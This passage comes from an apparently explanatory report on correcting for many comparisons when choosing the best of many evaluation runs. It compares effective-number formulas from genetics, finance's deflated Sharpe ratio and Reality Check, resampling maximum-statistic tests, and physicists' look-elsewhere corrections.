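| Galwey | 52 | 74.5% | 2.0% |
| Li–Ji | 41 | 74.4% | 2.5% |
| Exact calculation | 16 | 74.0% | 5% |
| Participation ratio | 1.6 | 72.7% | 25% |

The four genetics formulas are too strict here, but they raise the required score by at most one point. The participation ratio is much too lenient and would let through five times as many false claims as intended.

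The exact number for these runs depends on the significance threshold, rising from 6 at a global p-value of 50% to 40 at 0.1%, but none of the formulas takes the threshold as an input. The formulas summarise how the scores vary together, and many different rules can turn that summary into a number between 1 and k. The Cheverud–Nyholt formula and the participation ratio use the same information. Let q be the average squared correlation between different runs, which is 0.64 here. The first formula then simplifies to 1 + (k − 1)(1 − q) and the second to k / (1 + (k − 1)q). Both give k when q is 0 and 1 when q is 1. In between, the first falls in a straight line and the second drops steeply at first, so here they give 73 and 1.6 respectively.

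Gao's formula comes close to the full count because the 199 small eigenvalues are equal and together hold a fifth of the total, so reaching 99.5% of the total requires nearly all of them. Li–Ji reduces the large eigenvalue to 1.2 but adds the small ones at full value, which contributes 39.8. Galwey's formula takes square roots, which shrinks the large eigenvalue relative to the small ones, while the participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so the large one dominates.

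The errors grow with the size of the sweep. With 2,000 runs at the same correlation, the exact number at the 5% level is about 42, but the Li–Ji count rises from 41 to 401 and the Cheverud–Nyholt count from 73 to 721. The participation ratio stays at 1.6, because it cannot exceed 1/0.64 when all the correlations are 0.8. Extra runs keep adding chances of a lucky result, since each has some independent variation, but they add them slowly.

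The ordering is the same when the developer tests paired differences from a baseline, which correlate at 0.5 in this example. The exact count is 75, while Gao gives 198, Cheverud–Nyholt 150, Galwey 114, Li–Ji 101 and the participation ratio 3.9. For any of these formulas, the correlation matrix has to describe the statistic the developer tests.

### Checking the formulas against permutation

In genetics and related fields, researchers can check a formula's estimate against permutation, which is the reference standard. They shuffle the outcomes at random many times and record the smallest p-value each time, as Dudbridge and Gusnanto did. The 5th percentile of those p-values is the per-test threshold that gives a 5% chance of at least one false positive across all the tests. Dividing 0.05 by that threshold gives the effective number of tests.

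Nandy, Ghosh and Kechris (2025), in *DisCo P-ad*, made this comparison for 761 metabolites, small molecules in the blood. They simulated data resembling measurements from patients in a lung-disease study and tested each metabolite against a measure of lung function. The table shows the median effective number over 100 simulations for each sample size.

| Method | 100 people | 500 people | 1,000 people |
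|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 694 | 632 | 611 |
| Cheverud–Nyholt | 739 | 745 | 746 |
| Gao | 91 | 397 | 546 |
| Li–Ji | 140 | 303 | 331 |
| Galwey | 72 | 241 | 316 |

Three of the four formulas give too low a count here, the opposite of their error in the 200-run example. With 1,000 people, a researcher who corrected for 331 tests when the right number was 611 would have a false-claim rate of nearly 9% instead of 5%. This is probably because a 5% global level across 761 metabolites requires a local p-value below 0.0001, and moderately correlated tests rarely pass such a strict threshold together. The permutation count therefore stays near 761, while the formulas subtract a large amount for correlations that hardly matter at that threshold. A formula that is too cautious for a sweep with one strong shared part can be too lenient when the correlations are weaker and more scattered.

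The small samples also limit the count. A correlation matrix estimated from 100 people has at most 99 eigenvalues above zero, however many metabolites it covers, so Gao's count could not have exceeded 99. The same limit applies to a sweep with more runs than the evaluation set has items. With 200 runs on HumanEval's 164 problems, at least 37 eigenvalues would be zero even if the runs were independent.

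Nandy and colleagues got closer to the permutation numbers by splitting the metabolites into eight biological groups, estimating a count for each and adding the counts. With 1,000 people, this raised the Li–Ji total from 331 to 421. Splitting the metabolites into eight random groups instead raised it to 487. This suggests that much of the improvement came from ignoring correlations between groups, which pushes the total up, rather than from the biology.

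The formulas also don't use the outcome. When Nandy and colleagues tested the metabolites against sex instead of lung function, again with 1,000 people, the permutation number fell from 611 to 529, while the formulas gave almost the same counts as before. In the real data for 183 people with severe disease, 37 metabolites appeared to differ between men and women under the Cheverud–Nyholt correction, and 55 did under Galwey's.

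Eigenvalue formulas have done better on DNA sequences. Xu, Tachmazidou and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies*, divided a chromosome into overlapping windows of 50 rare variants and tested each window against 1,000 simulated traits. Li–Ji and a related method agreed well with the simulations. In these data a window correlates mainly with others nearby, and few substantial correlations extend beyond about 1,000 windows, so the chromosome behaves like a long series of separate searches. Memory and computing time limited the eigenvalue methods to about 2,000 windows at once, so the researchers used simulation for larger regions. The same methods may not work as well on other kinds of data, and other eigenvalue formulas can fail even on DNA. The one that Dudbridge and Gusnanto tried on genome-wide data gave an estimate nearly seven times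 too low.

The DNA results are weak support for using the eigenvalue formulas on a sweep, because item difficulty links every run in a sweep to every other. If the measured correlations are all roughly equal, the developer can skip those formulas and put the average correlation into the exact calculation for equal correlations. A sweep with several distinct families of runs needs a more flexible method.

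### Clustering trials in finance

Another method comes from finance, where researchers call each tested trading strategy a trial. *Detection of false investment strategies using unsupervised learning methods* (López de Prado and Lewis, 2019) presents an algorithm that groups trials into clusters and uses the number of clusters as the number of effectively uncorrelated trials. According to CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts, the algorithm looks for the grouping with high correlations within clusters and low correlations between them. It then repeats the clustering where the first result was poor and checks whether the average quality has improved.

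The count goes into the deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*. Its first step calculates the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

SR₀ = √V × expected maximum of N standard normal draws

The expected maximum comes from the same approximation that Pav uses, and √V converts it to the scale of a Sharpe ratio. The second step asks whether the winner's observed Sharpe ratio, SR, is convincingly above that bar:

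deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) )

T is the number of returns, such as daily gains and losses. The skewness g₃ measures how lopsided the returns are, and the kurtosis g₄ measures how often extreme ones occur. Both affect the precision of a Sharpe ratio. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 0.5 means the winner did exactly as well as luck alone would predict.

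*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) listed 545 trials in its ledger and used a test period of 139 days. The bar for one of its strategies was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day (about 4.1 per year), and none of its portfolios came near it. If clustering had reduced the 545 trials to 20, the bar would have fallen to about 0.16 per day.

Passing the deflated Sharpe ratio test at 0.95 is harder than passing an ordinary 5% test corrected for N trials, because the winner has to beat the expected maximum by 1.64 standard errors. For 200 independent trials, the threshold is about 4.4 standard errors, compared with 3.5 under Bonferroni's correction. If none of the 200 has any merit, the chance that one passes is roughly 0.1%. The test in effect asks for evidence that the winner's true performance exceeds the best result expected from luck alone, which is harder to show than that it is above zero.

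### Matching the count to the spread

The formula for SR₀ needs a standard deviation, √V, as well as a count, and a developer can easily correct for correlation twice, once in each. In the 200-run example, the spread among the scores on one set of items is about 0.65 points and reflects only the part of each score that the runs don't share. Multiplying this spread by the expected maximum for the full 200 runs gives the correct selection inflation of 1.8 points. Combining it with the effective number of 5.6 would give only 0.8 points. The effective number belongs with the standard error of a single score, which is 1.45 points.

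Recent finance papers combine the two inputs in different ways. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) uses the number of trials and the variance of their Sharpe ratios. These are consistent when the correlations are roughly equal, although real differences in quality among the trials increase the variance and raise the threshold. *QuantCortex* (2026) describes using the effective number of independent trials and the variance across those trials, which is consistent if the variance comes from one representative of each cluster. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* uses all the trials with the theoretical variance of a single Sharpe ratio, because most of its trials measured something other than a Sharpe ratio. This treats the trials as independent and sets the threshold too high if they are not.

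### Where clustering fails

Counting clusters assumes that trials in the same cluster are practically identical and that trials in different clusters are unrelated. The 200 runs violate the first assumption. Every pair has the same correlation, so a clustering algorithm has no basis for dividing them and would naturally put them all in one cluster. The expected maximum of one draw is zero, so a count of one would imply no selection inflation, but the actual inflation is 1.8 points.

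Nikolopoulos simulated searches that each tested 500 strategies with no predictive power and kept the one whose result was furthest from zero in either direction. The table gives the selected strategy's average distance from zero, in standard errors, for different numbers of clusters and correlations within them. A single strategy chosen in advance would average 0.80.

| Correlation within clusters | 1 cluster | 5 clusters | 100 clusters |
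|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.57 | 2.78 |
| 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.81 | 2.91 |
| 0.8 | 2.07 | 2.58 | 3.18 |
| 0.6 | 2.56 | 2.91 | 3.26 |

An investor who counted clusters would expect the result in the top row, whatever the correlation within each cluster. This is a reasonable approximation with 100 clusters, but with one cluster at a correlation of 0.8 it leaves out more than half of the winner's apparent success. Even at a correlation of 0.99 the difference is visible, because 500 almost identical strategies still have many small individual differences from which to pick the best.

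The participation ratio still leads to predictions that are too low. For one cluster at 0.8 it gives a count of 1.6, from which Nikolopoulos predicted an average winner of 1.01 standard errors, about half the observed 2.07. With five clusters the prediction was 1.83 against an observed 2.58, 29% too low, and it improved further as the number of clusters grew. Li and colleagues found a related weakness in panels of judges. The ratio ignores the sign of each correlation and the size of each judge's errors, and they constructed a four-judge panel in which the ratio rises while the panel's average answer becomes less accurate.

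Nikolopoulos also tested searches that resemble machine-learning sweeps. One tried 400 settings of XGBoost, a widely used learning algorithm, on random data with nothing to predict. The participation ratio for these settings was 2.93, meaning they should have been equivalent to 2.93 independent strategies. With that many independent tests at the 5% level, about 14% of searches should have produced a winner that looked significant, but 88% did, which corresponds to an effective number of about 42. The estimate for a simpler linear model was closer but still too low. The participation ratio for its 400 settings was 1.73, but 36% of searches produced a false winner, which corresponds to between 8 and 9 independent tests.

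Part of the discrepancy may come from measuring similarity at the wrong stage. A trading strategy turns a model's continuous predictions into decisions to buy or sell, often by acting only when a prediction passes a threshold. Two models with nearly identical predictions can therefore make different trades. In a simulation with 1,000 sets of predictions correlated at 0.9, the participation ratio was 1.24 for the predictions and up to 3.34 for the trades. The average winner rose from 1.82 to 2.63 standard errors. Language-model evaluations have an equivalent step when a scorer marks an answer right or wrong, since two runs that assign almost the same probabilities to their answers can still receive different marks. The developer should therefore compute correlations from the marks that make up the score. This alone won't make the participation ratio reliable, because even without a threshold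 the average winner was 1.82 standard errors, far above the 0.80 expected from one strategy.

*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) estimates the effective number of trials from the settings alone, by applying an eigenvalue method to the parameters that the search tried. A developer could therefore calculate the count before running anything. But the distance between settings doesn't reliably predict how different the results will be. A small change in the learning rate may make training collapse, and an unimportant setting may change a lot without affecting any answer.

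All these methods require a record of the trials that were not selected. The search system in *What survives honest evaluation?* runs every candidate through a single evaluation program that logs it, so no trial can go missing. When the history of trials is incomplete, *QuantCortex* reports ordinary performance figures and intervals that apply only to the strategies in the study, without claiming to correct for the search.

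## Can resampling the evaluation items replace the count?

Eigenvalue formulas and clustering reduce the correlations among runs to one number, which the developer then puts into a correction designed for independent runs. A developer who has stored every run's mark on every item does not need that number. A maximum-statistic test uses the stored marks to estimate how far ahead of the baseline the best of these runs would be by luck alone, which gives the global p-value directly.

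### The test, step by step

Suppose the table has 1,000 rows, one per item, and 201 columns, one for the baseline and one for each of 200 runs. An entry is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

1. Subtract the baseline's mark from each run's mark on the same item. The result is 1 where only the run is right, −1 where only the baseline is right, and 0 where they agree.
2. Divide each run's average difference by its standard error. The largest of these 200 standardised differences is the observed winner's.
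3. Subtract each run's average difference from all the entries in its column. Every column now averages zero, so no run in this centred table is better than the baseline, but the noise is unchanged.
4. Draw 1,000 items at random with replacement, copying the whole row each time. Some items will appear several times and others not at all. Divide each run's new average by its standard error from step 2, and record only the largest of the 200 results.
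5. Repeat step 4 10,000 times. The global p-value is the fraction of recorded maxima that are at least as large as the observed winner's standardised difference.

In another version of step 4, the developer keeps every item once and multiplies each row of differences by +1 or −1 at random. The random signs make every run's expected average zero, so step 3 is unnecessary.

The run with the highest score may not have the largest standardised difference, because some runs have noisier differences than others. If the developer selected a run without the largest one, comparing that run's standardised difference with the recorded maxima is still safe.

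The test takes little compute because it needs no new model outputs. Resampling a table with 1,000 items and 200 runs 10,000 times takes about two billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The permutation tests that Nandy and colleagues used as their reference standard required fitting 761 regressions again for every shuffle, which they describe as computationally prohibitive for large datasets.

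### Why the rows must stay whole

Suppose the baseline gets an item wrong and 120 of the 200 runs get it right. If a resample includes that item three times, all 120 runs gain three correct answers over the baseline, just as they would gain on a real evaluation set with more questions of that kind. The scores of runs that succeed on the same items therefore rise and fall together across resamples.

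If w is the number of times a resample includes an item, and c is a run's centred difference on that item, the run's new average is the sum of w × c over all items, divided by n. The value of w is the same for every run. Over many resamples, the covariance between the averages of runs j and k is therefore:

(1/n²) × Σ (c for run j × c for run k)

This is the usual estimate of the covariance between the two runs' average differences, and it holds for all 19,900 pairs of runs at once, so the developer doesn't have to calculate a correlation matrix or decide how many families of runs the sweep contains.

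Drawing a separate set of items for each run would make these covariances zero, so the test would treat the runs as independent. For 200 runs whose paired differences correlate at 0.5, this would raise the 5% threshold from 3.2 to 3.5 standard errors.

### The effective number as a by-product

Suppose the winner leads the baseline by 2.88 standard errors, which gives a local p-value of 0.002. If 600 of the 10,000 recorded maxima are at least 2.88, the global p-value is 0.06, and the result narrowly misses the 5% level. Bonferroni's correction for 200 runs would have given 0.4. The implied effective number is:

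ln(1 − 0.06) / ln(1 − 0.002) = 30.9

At this threshold, the 200 runs are equivalent to about 31 independent ones. This number is useful for describing how much the runs overlap, but the test produces it and doesn't need it as an input.

The estimate of the effective number is also less precise than it looks, because the global p-value comes from a limited number of random resamples. With 10,000 resamples, that randomness alone produces a range of about 28 to 34. With 500, the range is 20 to 42.

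### Westfall and Young, and White's Reality Check

Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described resampling tests of this kind in their 1993 book, *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing*. Their procedures keep each subject's measurements together, which accounts for the correlation between measurements without a formula for it. To control false claims about individual comparisons when some effects are real, the procedures rely on a condition called subset pivotality. In a sweep, this condition would mean that the joint distribution of the statistics for runs with no real improvement doesn't depend on how good the other runs are.

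White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, developed a bootstrap test for economists who try many forecasting models on the same historical data. The Reality Check tests whether the best of those models truly beats a benchmark. White applied it to daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, using 29 indicators of the kind that commodity traders follow. Every combination of three indicators gave one model, and White compared the forecasts of all 3,654 models with a simple benchmark over 758 days.

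The best model predicted the market's direction correctly on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark. White also compared the models by squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. The last column below shows the results of applying the Šidák-based formula to White's p-values.

| Measure | Local p-value of the best model | Global p-value | Implied effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
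| Squared error | 0.107 | 0.367 | 4 |
| Direction | 0.0036 | 0.204 | 63 |

An analyst who ignored the search would have taken the directional result, with its local p-value of 0.0036, as strong evidence. Bonferroni's correction for 3,654 models would have raised the global p-value to 1, the maximum. The Reality Check gives 0.204, which is still unconvincing. The estimate of 63 effective comparisons is rough, because White used only 500 resamples and a p-value of 0.0036 corresponds to about two of them.

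White also tracked the global p-value as the search went on. It fell whenever a new best model appeared and otherwise rose slowly, sometimes staying flat because the forecasts were highly correlated. Adding many similar models to a search therefore does not necessarily erase the evidence for a good one.

### How poor runs weaken the Reality Check

White's test uses raw average differences instead of standardised ones, so a few noisy runs can determine the threshold. Suppose the evaluation set has four-option multiple-choice questions, and ten additional runs collapse in training and guess at random. On about 60% of the items, either such a run or a baseline with 70% accuracy is right, but not both. The standard error of the run's paired difference is 2.0 points, compared with 0.92 for the other 200 runs in the running example. None of the ten has any chance of winning, but after centring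 they often produce the largest average in a resample. This raises the lead the winner needs at the 5% level from 2.9 points to about 4.9. With standardised differences, it would hardly change.

Centring also reduces power. The Reality Check treats every run as exactly equal to the baseline, because a false claim is most likely in that case. A run that is clearly 20 points worse therefore still competes in the resamples as if it matched the baseline.

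In 2005, Peter Hansen published a test of superior predictive ability that addresses both problems. It standardises the differences, and it does not raise a run's average difference to zero if the standardised difference is below −√(2 ln ln n). With 1,000 items, this cut-off is about two standard errors below the baseline. Runs below it keep their poor averages in the resamples and rarely produce the maximum. If 150 of the 200 runs were far below the cut-off but no noisier than the rest, the required lead would fall from 2.9 points to about 2.6. Standardising matters more than the cut-off in a sweep with collapsed runs, but both changes are easy to make.

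### Finding more than one improvement

Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf, also in 2005, extended the approach to identify every run that beats the baseline. Their step-down procedure calculates a threshold for all the runs and accepts those that exceed it. It then removes the accepted runs, recalculates the threshold from the remaining runs, and repeats until no more pass. If 100 of the 200 runs passed at the first step, the required lead for the rest would fall from 2.9 to 2.8 points.

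The proof that this is safe is short. When the procedure first accepts a run that is no better than the baseline, all the other such runs are still in the table. The current threshold is therefore at least as high as the threshold for those runs alone, and the chance that any of them exceeds that second threshold by luck is at most 5%. The argument doesn't need subset pivotality. In a sweep that ends with one selected system, though, the later steps add nothing if that system has the largest standardised difference, because the first step has already determined whether to accept it.

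A developer may instead want to know which runs are practically tied for first place. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) describes the model confidence set, which Hansen and two colleagues introduced in 2011. The procedure starts with all the models and tests whether they perform equally well. If the test rejects equality, the procedure removes a model and repeats the test until it no longer rejects equality. The remaining set contains the best model with a chosen level of confidence.

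### More runs than items

A large sweep on a small benchmark can easily have more runs than items. *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato, 2012) proves that resampling can still work in that case. Its method, the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap, multiplies each centred row by its own standard normal draw, sums each column, and records the largest total. This resembles sign flipping, with a normal draw in place of each sign. The paper also shows that ordinary resampling with replacement is equivalent for large samples.

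For marks that lie within fixed limits, such as right or wrong, the main conditions are:

- The rows are independent of one another, though the runs within a row can be correlated in any way.
- The variance of each run's differences stays above some fixed minimum.
- (ln p)⁷/n shrinks towards zero as the evaluation set grows, where p is the number of runs and n is the number of items.

Unlike the eigenvalue counts, the bootstrap can remain accurate when the runs far outnumber the items, because its accuracy depends on the number of runs only through its logarithm. It depends mainly on the largest error in any single covariance, which can be small even with that many runs.

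The third condition doesn't tell a developer how many items are enough, because the theorem describes how quickly the error shrinks but leaves the constants unspecified. For 200 runs and 1,000 items the ratio is about 117, which is far from zero but doesn't establish that the error is large. To check a particular sweep, a developer can run a simulation that treats the centred table as the whole population of questions, draws many artificial evaluation sets from it, and counts how often the full test makes a false claim.

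### Items that come in groups

The method leads to false claims far too often if the rows are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 questions cover 100 passages of text, with ten questions each, and a run's paired differences on the same passage have a correlation of 0.2. The true standard error is then √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 1.67, times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. In the 200-run example, resampling single questions would lead to a false claim about half the time instead of 5% of the time.

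The remedy is to resample whole passages with all their questions, or to use one random sign or multiplier for each passage. White handled a similar problem in financial data by resampling blocks of consecutive days, with random lengths that averaged two days in the S&P 500 example. In most evaluation sets the groups are known in advance, so the developer doesn't have to choose a block length. But the effective sample size is then closer to the number of passages than to the number of questions.

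### Too few disagreements

Resampling with replacement can overstate the evidence when a run disagrees with the baseline on only a few items, which can happen with a small evaluation set. Suppose a run wins all three of its disagreements. If each was equally likely to go either way, the chance of this is 1/8, or 0.125. Sign flipping gives that value, but resampling with replacement gives a local p-value of about 0.08. The same problem occurs on a large evaluation set if a run is almost identical to the baseline, because the variance of its differences is then close to zero.

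Sign flipping is the better choice here, though with many runs it isn't exact either. It assumes that each row of differences is as likely as the same row with every sign reversed. When most systems get most items right, this assumption usually fails, because more items are missed only by the baseline than are solved only by the baseline. This asymmetry matters less as the number of items grows.

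Resampling cannot add evidence to a small evaluation set. In the 200-run example, the winner needs a local p-value of about 0.0007 to pass at the 5% global level. A run that wins every disagreement needs at least 11 disagreements to reach that threshold, because 1/2¹¹ is about 0.0005 and 1/2¹⁰ is about 0.001, which is too large. On an evaluation set of 30 items, 11 wins and no losses is a lead of about 37 percentage points.

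### Missing runs and missing marks

The maximum is taken only over the columns in the table, so it doesn't correct for runs that weren't logged. If the developer made 200 runs but logged only 50, including the winner, the false-claim rate in the running example would be about 11% instead of 5%. If only the winner's log was kept, the test becomes the uncorrected local test, and the rate is about 65%.

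Finance researchers have tried to reconstruct searches that nobody recorded. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White expanded the 26 trading rules from an earlier study to the full set they thought those rules were drawn from. They then applied the Reality Check to 100 years of daily data on the Dow Jones Industrial Average. A developer could likewise rerun the discarded settings from a known grid, but someone who changed prompts by hand may not remember what they tried.

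If the log contains only total scores, the developer can't calculate the correlations or even the standard error of a paired difference. A cautious fallback is to treat the scores as independent and apply Bonferroni's correction. For 200 runs on 1,000 items, the winner would then need a lead of 7.1 points instead of 2.9.

White's implementation avoids storing the full table. The developer fixes the random resamples at the start of the search and keeps one running maximum for each. After each new run, the developer calculates the run's result in every resample, updates the maxima, and can then delete the run's marks. Researchers in different places can continue the same search by sharing the maxima and the random seed. However, the developer must choose the baseline in advance and can't later use the step-down procedure, which needs the separate columns.

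### What the p-value covers

Resampling items treats the trained systems as fixed. Williams distinguishes comparing trained predictors from comparing learning algorithms, whose results also vary with the training data. A low global p-value therefore supports a claim only about the stored runs, and the same recipe might not beat the baseline after retraining. Resampling also doesn't correct the winner's inflated score. With enough items, even a trivial improvement can be statistically significant, and Williams recommends Bayesian methods partly because of such problems with significance tests.

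The resamples also keep the list of runs fixed. This is appropriate if the developer chose all 200 settings before seeing any scores. If earlier scores guided later choices, a different draw of items would have led to different runs, and the table has no columns for those runs.

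## How do particle physicists count trials over a continuous range?

Eigenvalue formulas and resampling both start from a finite list of runs. A physicist searching for a new particle has no such list, because the particle could have any mass within a continuous range. An excess at one mass is weaker evidence if the physicist would have accepted a similar excess at any other mass, a problem called the look-elsewhere effect. Although the range contains infinitely many masses, the trials factor that corrects for this effect is finite, often between ten and a few hundred.

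### Searching for a bump

Most new particles decay almost as soon as a collision creates them, so a detector records only their decay products. Physicists use the energies and directions of those products to calculate the mass of whatever produced them, and plot the results from many collisions as a histogram. A new particle would add a bump near its mass to the smooth background from known processes.

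To test one mass, physicists fit the histogram with the background alone, then with the background plus a bump centred on that mass, whose chosen shape is called the template. The statistic q is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the second fit's likelihood to the first's. With plenty of data and no new particle, q behaves like the square of a standard normal draw. The square root of q, Z, is the local significance, which physicists express in standard errors (sigma).

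Sliding the template across the range gives a curve of Z against mass. The curve is smooth because tests at neighbouring masses use almost the same collisions. For a bell-shaped template of width ω, two tests a distance d apart have a correlation of about exp(−d²/4ω²), which is 0.78 at one width, 0.37 at two and 0.02 at four. The infinitely many masses within one width therefore give little more than one chance of a fluke.

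Grosso and colleagues show this with simulated data on a scale from 0 to 10 and a template of width 0.2. When they tested 100 equally spaced masses, the trials factor at a local significance of 3.2 sigma was about 48. With 350 masses, it was about 50, whereas the Bonferroni factor would have risen from 100 to 350.

Physicists can find the global p-value by simulating many background-only datasets, scanning each one exactly as they scanned the real data, and recording the highest Z from each scan. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing*, point out that this needs no separate correction, because the simulated maxima already include the effect of the search. The maximum-statistic test works for the same reason. But a 5 sigma result has a p-value of about 3 in 10 million, so measuring it would take at least ten million simulated scans.

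### Davies's bound

The statistician Robert Davies found a shortcut in 1977 and extended it to likelihood ratios in 1987. It uses upcrossings, the points where the curve rises through a given level.

If the highest point of the curve is above some level, then either the curve was above that level at the lowest mass, or it rose through the level at least once at a higher mass. The chance that the maximum exceeds the level is therefore at most the sum of the chances of these two events.

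The first chance is the local p-value, because the lowest mass is a single mass fixed in advance. The second is at most the expected number of upcrossings, since every dataset with at least one upcrossing adds 1 or more to the count. This gives Davies's bound:

global p ≤ local p + expected number of upcrossings

Unlike Bonferroni's correction, Davies's bound counts a fluctuation only once, even if it lifts the curve above the level at a thousand neighbouring masses. The bound is loose at low levels, where one dataset often has several upcrossings, and nearly exact at high levels, where even one upcrossing is rare.

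Ananiev and Read (2022), in *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor*, quote a general formula in which the rate of upcrossings at a given level is the curve's probability density at that level multiplied by its average upward slope there. When Z has the same spread at every mass, its slope doesn't depend on its height, so only the density changes with the level. For a normal distribution, the density is proportional to e^(−Z²/2). The expected number of upcrossings therefore falls by the same factor as the level rises, and a physicist who knows it at one level can calculate it at any other.

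### The Gross–Vitells recipe

Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, turned Davies's result into a practical procedure:

1. Simulate about 100 datasets that contain only background.
2. Scan each dataset across the whole range, with the same template as for the real data.
3. Choose a low level of q, called c₀, and find the average number of upcrossings of that level.
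4. Multiply the average by e^(−(c − c₀)/2), where c is the highest q in the real data. This is the expected number of upcrossings of c.
5. Add the local p-value to get an upper bound on the global p-value.

Almost every simulated dataset has several upcrossings at the low level, so a small number of simulations gives a precise average count.

Gross and Vitells tried the procedure on a model with masses from 0 to 120 and a bell-shaped bump that grew wider at higher masses. They set c₀ to 0.5, or about 0.7 sigma, and 100 simulations averaged 4.34 upcrossings, with a standard error of 0.11. They also measured the global p-value directly by scanning about a million simulated datasets, and the bound agreed closely with it at high significance. Ananiev and Read later repeated the count with a million simulations and got 4.307.

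The expected number of upcrossings is R × e^(−Z²/2), where R is constant for a given search. Multiplying 4.34 by e^(0.25) gives R, which Gross and Vitells report as 5.58 and interpret as the effective number of independent search regions.

### From regions to a trials factor

Gross and Vitells count deficits as well as excesses, so the local p-value in their example is two-sided. For large Z it is approximately √(2/π) × e^(−Z²/2) / Z. Dividing Davies's bound by this expression cancels the exponential and leaves the ratio of the global to the local p-value:

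trials factor ≈ 1 + √(π/2) × R × Z

The square root is about 1.25. The table compares this approximation with the bound itself for R = 5.58.

| Local significance | Local p-value | Bound on global p-value | Trials factor from the bound | Trials factor from the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 0.0027 | 0.065 | 24 | 22 |
| 4 sigma | 0.000063 | 0.0019 | 31 | 29 |
| 5 sigma | 0.00000057 | 0.000021 | 37 | 36 |

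The trials factor rises with significance, even though the number of regions stays at 5.58. Within each region, the fit can still shift the template slightly to the mass where the fluctuation looks strongest. Gross and Vitells show that this freedom acts like one more fitted parameter and has a larger effect at higher significance. One region counts as about four tests at fixed masses when Z is 3, and about six when Z is 5.

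The effective number of comparisons is therefore also about 22 at 3 sigma and 36 at 5 sigma. Using 5.58 in the Šidák formula instead would make the global p-value about four times too small at 3 sigma and more than six times too small at 5 sigma.

The number of regions also depends on a convention. Counting only excesses halves both the expected number of upcrossings and the local p-value. R falls from 5.58 to 2.79, but the trials factor stays the same because the coefficient doubles from √(π/2) to √(2π).

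### The width of the template

The range alone doesn't determine the trials factor. A narrow template responds to narrow fluctuations, so the curve rises and falls more often and has more upcrossings. For a bell-shaped template much narrower than the range, Grosso and colleagues derive the number of regions from Davies's formula, counting only excesses:

R = range / (2√2 × π × ω)

In their example, with a range of 10 and a width of 0.2, R is 5.6. This is close to the Gross–Vitells figure only by coincidence, and it implies a trials factor about twice as large because it counts only excesses. At 3.2 sigma the formula gives a factor of 49, compared with about 50 in direct simulations. Halving the width to 0.1 would raise the factor to about 98 with the same data, background and range.

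Physicists often estimate the trials factor as the search range divided by the width of the template. In many searches the template is as wide as the detector's measurement error, so a more precise detector leads to a larger correction. Grosso and colleagues find that this estimate is about right at 3 sigma but too low at 5 sigma, where the actual factor is about 1.5 times as large.

Ananiev and Read find that the scan misses some upcrossings if the spacing between tested masses exceeds about a third of the distance over which the curve stays correlated. If the spacing is wider than the peaks, the tests are almost independent and Bonferroni's correction is accurate. The Gross–Vitells recipe is then too strict, by about a factor of two in one of Grosso and colleagues' examples, because it assumes a smooth curve between the tested points.

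### Two or more dimensions

Some searches vary two quantities at once, such as the mass and width of a particle or the two coordinates of a point in the sky. The curve becomes a surface, and upcrossings no longer have a clear meaning. Vitells and Gross (2011), in *Estimating the significance of a signal in a multi-dimensional search*, replace the upcrossing count with the Euler characteristic of the area where the surface is above a given level. In two dimensions, this is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes.

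At a low level, the area has many pieces and many holes. At a high level, there is usually nothing above the level and occasionally one small island, so the Euler characteristic is usually 0 and occasionally 1. Its expected value is then close to the probability that the surface exceeds the level anywhere, which is the global p-value. For a two-dimensional search, the expected value at a level c of q is:

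local p + e^(−c/2) × (N₁ + √c × N₂)

The constants N₁ and N₂ depend on the search, and a physicist can estimate them by measuring the average Euler characteristic at two low levels.

Vitells and Gross applied the method to IceCube, a detector at the South Pole used to search for sources of neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter. They divided part of the sky into pixels and simulated about a year of background. Across 20 simulations, the Euler characteristic averaged 33.5 at level 0 and 94.6 at level 1, which gave N₁ = 33 and N₂ = 123. The resulting formula agreed with about 200,000 full simulations, more closely at smaller p-values.

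One of their background maps had a point with q above 16, or more than 4 sigma. The local p-value at that level is about 0.00006, but the formula gives a global p-value of about 0.18. A spot that bright would appear somewhere in nearly one in five maps with no real source. The trials factor is about 2,800, and it grows roughly with the square of the significance, because the fit can now adjust two coordinates.

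*Testing One Hypothesis Multiple Times* (2018) also uses the expected Euler characteristic for searches in several dimensions, and calls the approximation a heuristic. The approximation is least reliable at low significance, where Ananiev and Read found it too cautious in one dimension. It appeared even more so in their two-dimensional example.

### Using the width of the observed peak

Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, estimate the trials factor without simulations. A Bayesian analysis averages the likelihood over every mass the particle might have. If the data favour only a narrow peak, most of the range contributes almost nothing, and the average is much lower than the maximum. Bayer and Seljak use the size of this reduction as the trials factor:

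trials factor = range / (√(2π) × σ)

Here σ is the uncertainty in the fitted mass, calculated from the curvature of q at its peak. The formula in effect counts how many peaks of the observed width would fit in the range. This width is smaller than the template's because a strong excess determines the mass more precisely. For a bell-shaped template, σ is about √2 × ω / Z, so the factor grows in proportion to Z, as in the Gross–Vitells formula.

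To get a global p-value, Bayer and Seljak divide the range into many small pieces and apply the Šidák formula to them. As the pieces become infinitely small, the result approaches:

global p = 1 − exp(−trials factor × local p)

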